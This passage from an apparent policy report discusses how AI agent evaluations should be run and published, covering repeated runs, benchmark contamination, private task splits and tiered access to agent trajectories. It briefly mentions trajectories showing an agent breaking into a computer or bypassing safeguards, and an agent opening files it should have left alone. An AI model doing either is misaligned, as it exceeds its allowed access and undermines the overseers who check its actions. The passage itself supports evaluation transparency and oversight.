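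The Princeton researchers want firmer rules. They ask NIST to require repeated runs, such as the five per task in their own study, and to treat reliability as a goal of evaluation alongside capability. They also want reports to include the variance on each task, the worst outcomes and how serious the failures were.

There is a strong case for requiring repeated runs when an agent will work unsupervised. A universal rule of five runs per task would be harder to defend, because a team that wants only an average over many tasks may do better to run more tasks once each. A more flexible rule would require evaluators to state how many runs they made and limit their claims to what those runs support, so an evaluator with one run per task could publish a pass rate but could not call the agent reliable.

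As of early December 2026, NIST had not announced a final version. The International Network's July guidance does not cover agents and refers readers to the draft for advice on them. The centre responsible for the draft has become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its newest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a different kind of test, which measures how much AI improves what people can do. Comments on it are open until February 22, 2027.

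### Reasons for withholding results

The most common objection to full publication is contamination. Once tasks and answers are public, developers may train models on them, deliberately or not, and the benchmark then measures memory as well as ability. Publishing trajectories can leak a task even if its makers keep the original files private, because trajectories usually contain the instructions and often a correct solution.

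In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) recommends keeping part of every benchmark private. Testers can then compare scores on the public and private tasks. If an agent scores 80% on 100 public tasks and 65% on 100 private ones, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which suggests contamination, provided the makers split the tasks at random. ISED warns that a small private part gives limited protection, because developers can generate new training material from whatever is public.

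Some trajectories also contain personal information or a company's confidential files. Others would help an attacker, for example by showing how an agent broke into a computer or how to bypass a model's safeguards. Developers may regard their scaffolds' prompts and their models' reasoning as trade secrets.

These are reasons to withhold particular content, but they rarely justify publishing only an average. An evaluator can identify private tasks by number in a table that gives each run's result, cost and reason for stopping. Readers could use it to calculate pass^k, compare agents in pairs and count crashes without seeing the questions. The table could also include each task's subject and difficulty level without revealing the answer.

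ISED suggests different levels of access to trajectories. The public would get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers would get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer would get detailed findings about its own system. Rollout cards fit this arrangement because each one records whether its trajectories are complete, redacted or restricted.

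Restricted access also has drawbacks. Someone has to vet the applicants, and redaction can remove evidence that an analyst needs. For instance, if an evaluator deletes file paths to protect a company, nobody can check whether the agent opened a file it should have left alone. Everyone else has to trust the few people who saw the full record. That trust is easier to justify when those people are independent of the developer and free to publish their findings. ISED asks evaluators to disclose any relationship that might influence them.
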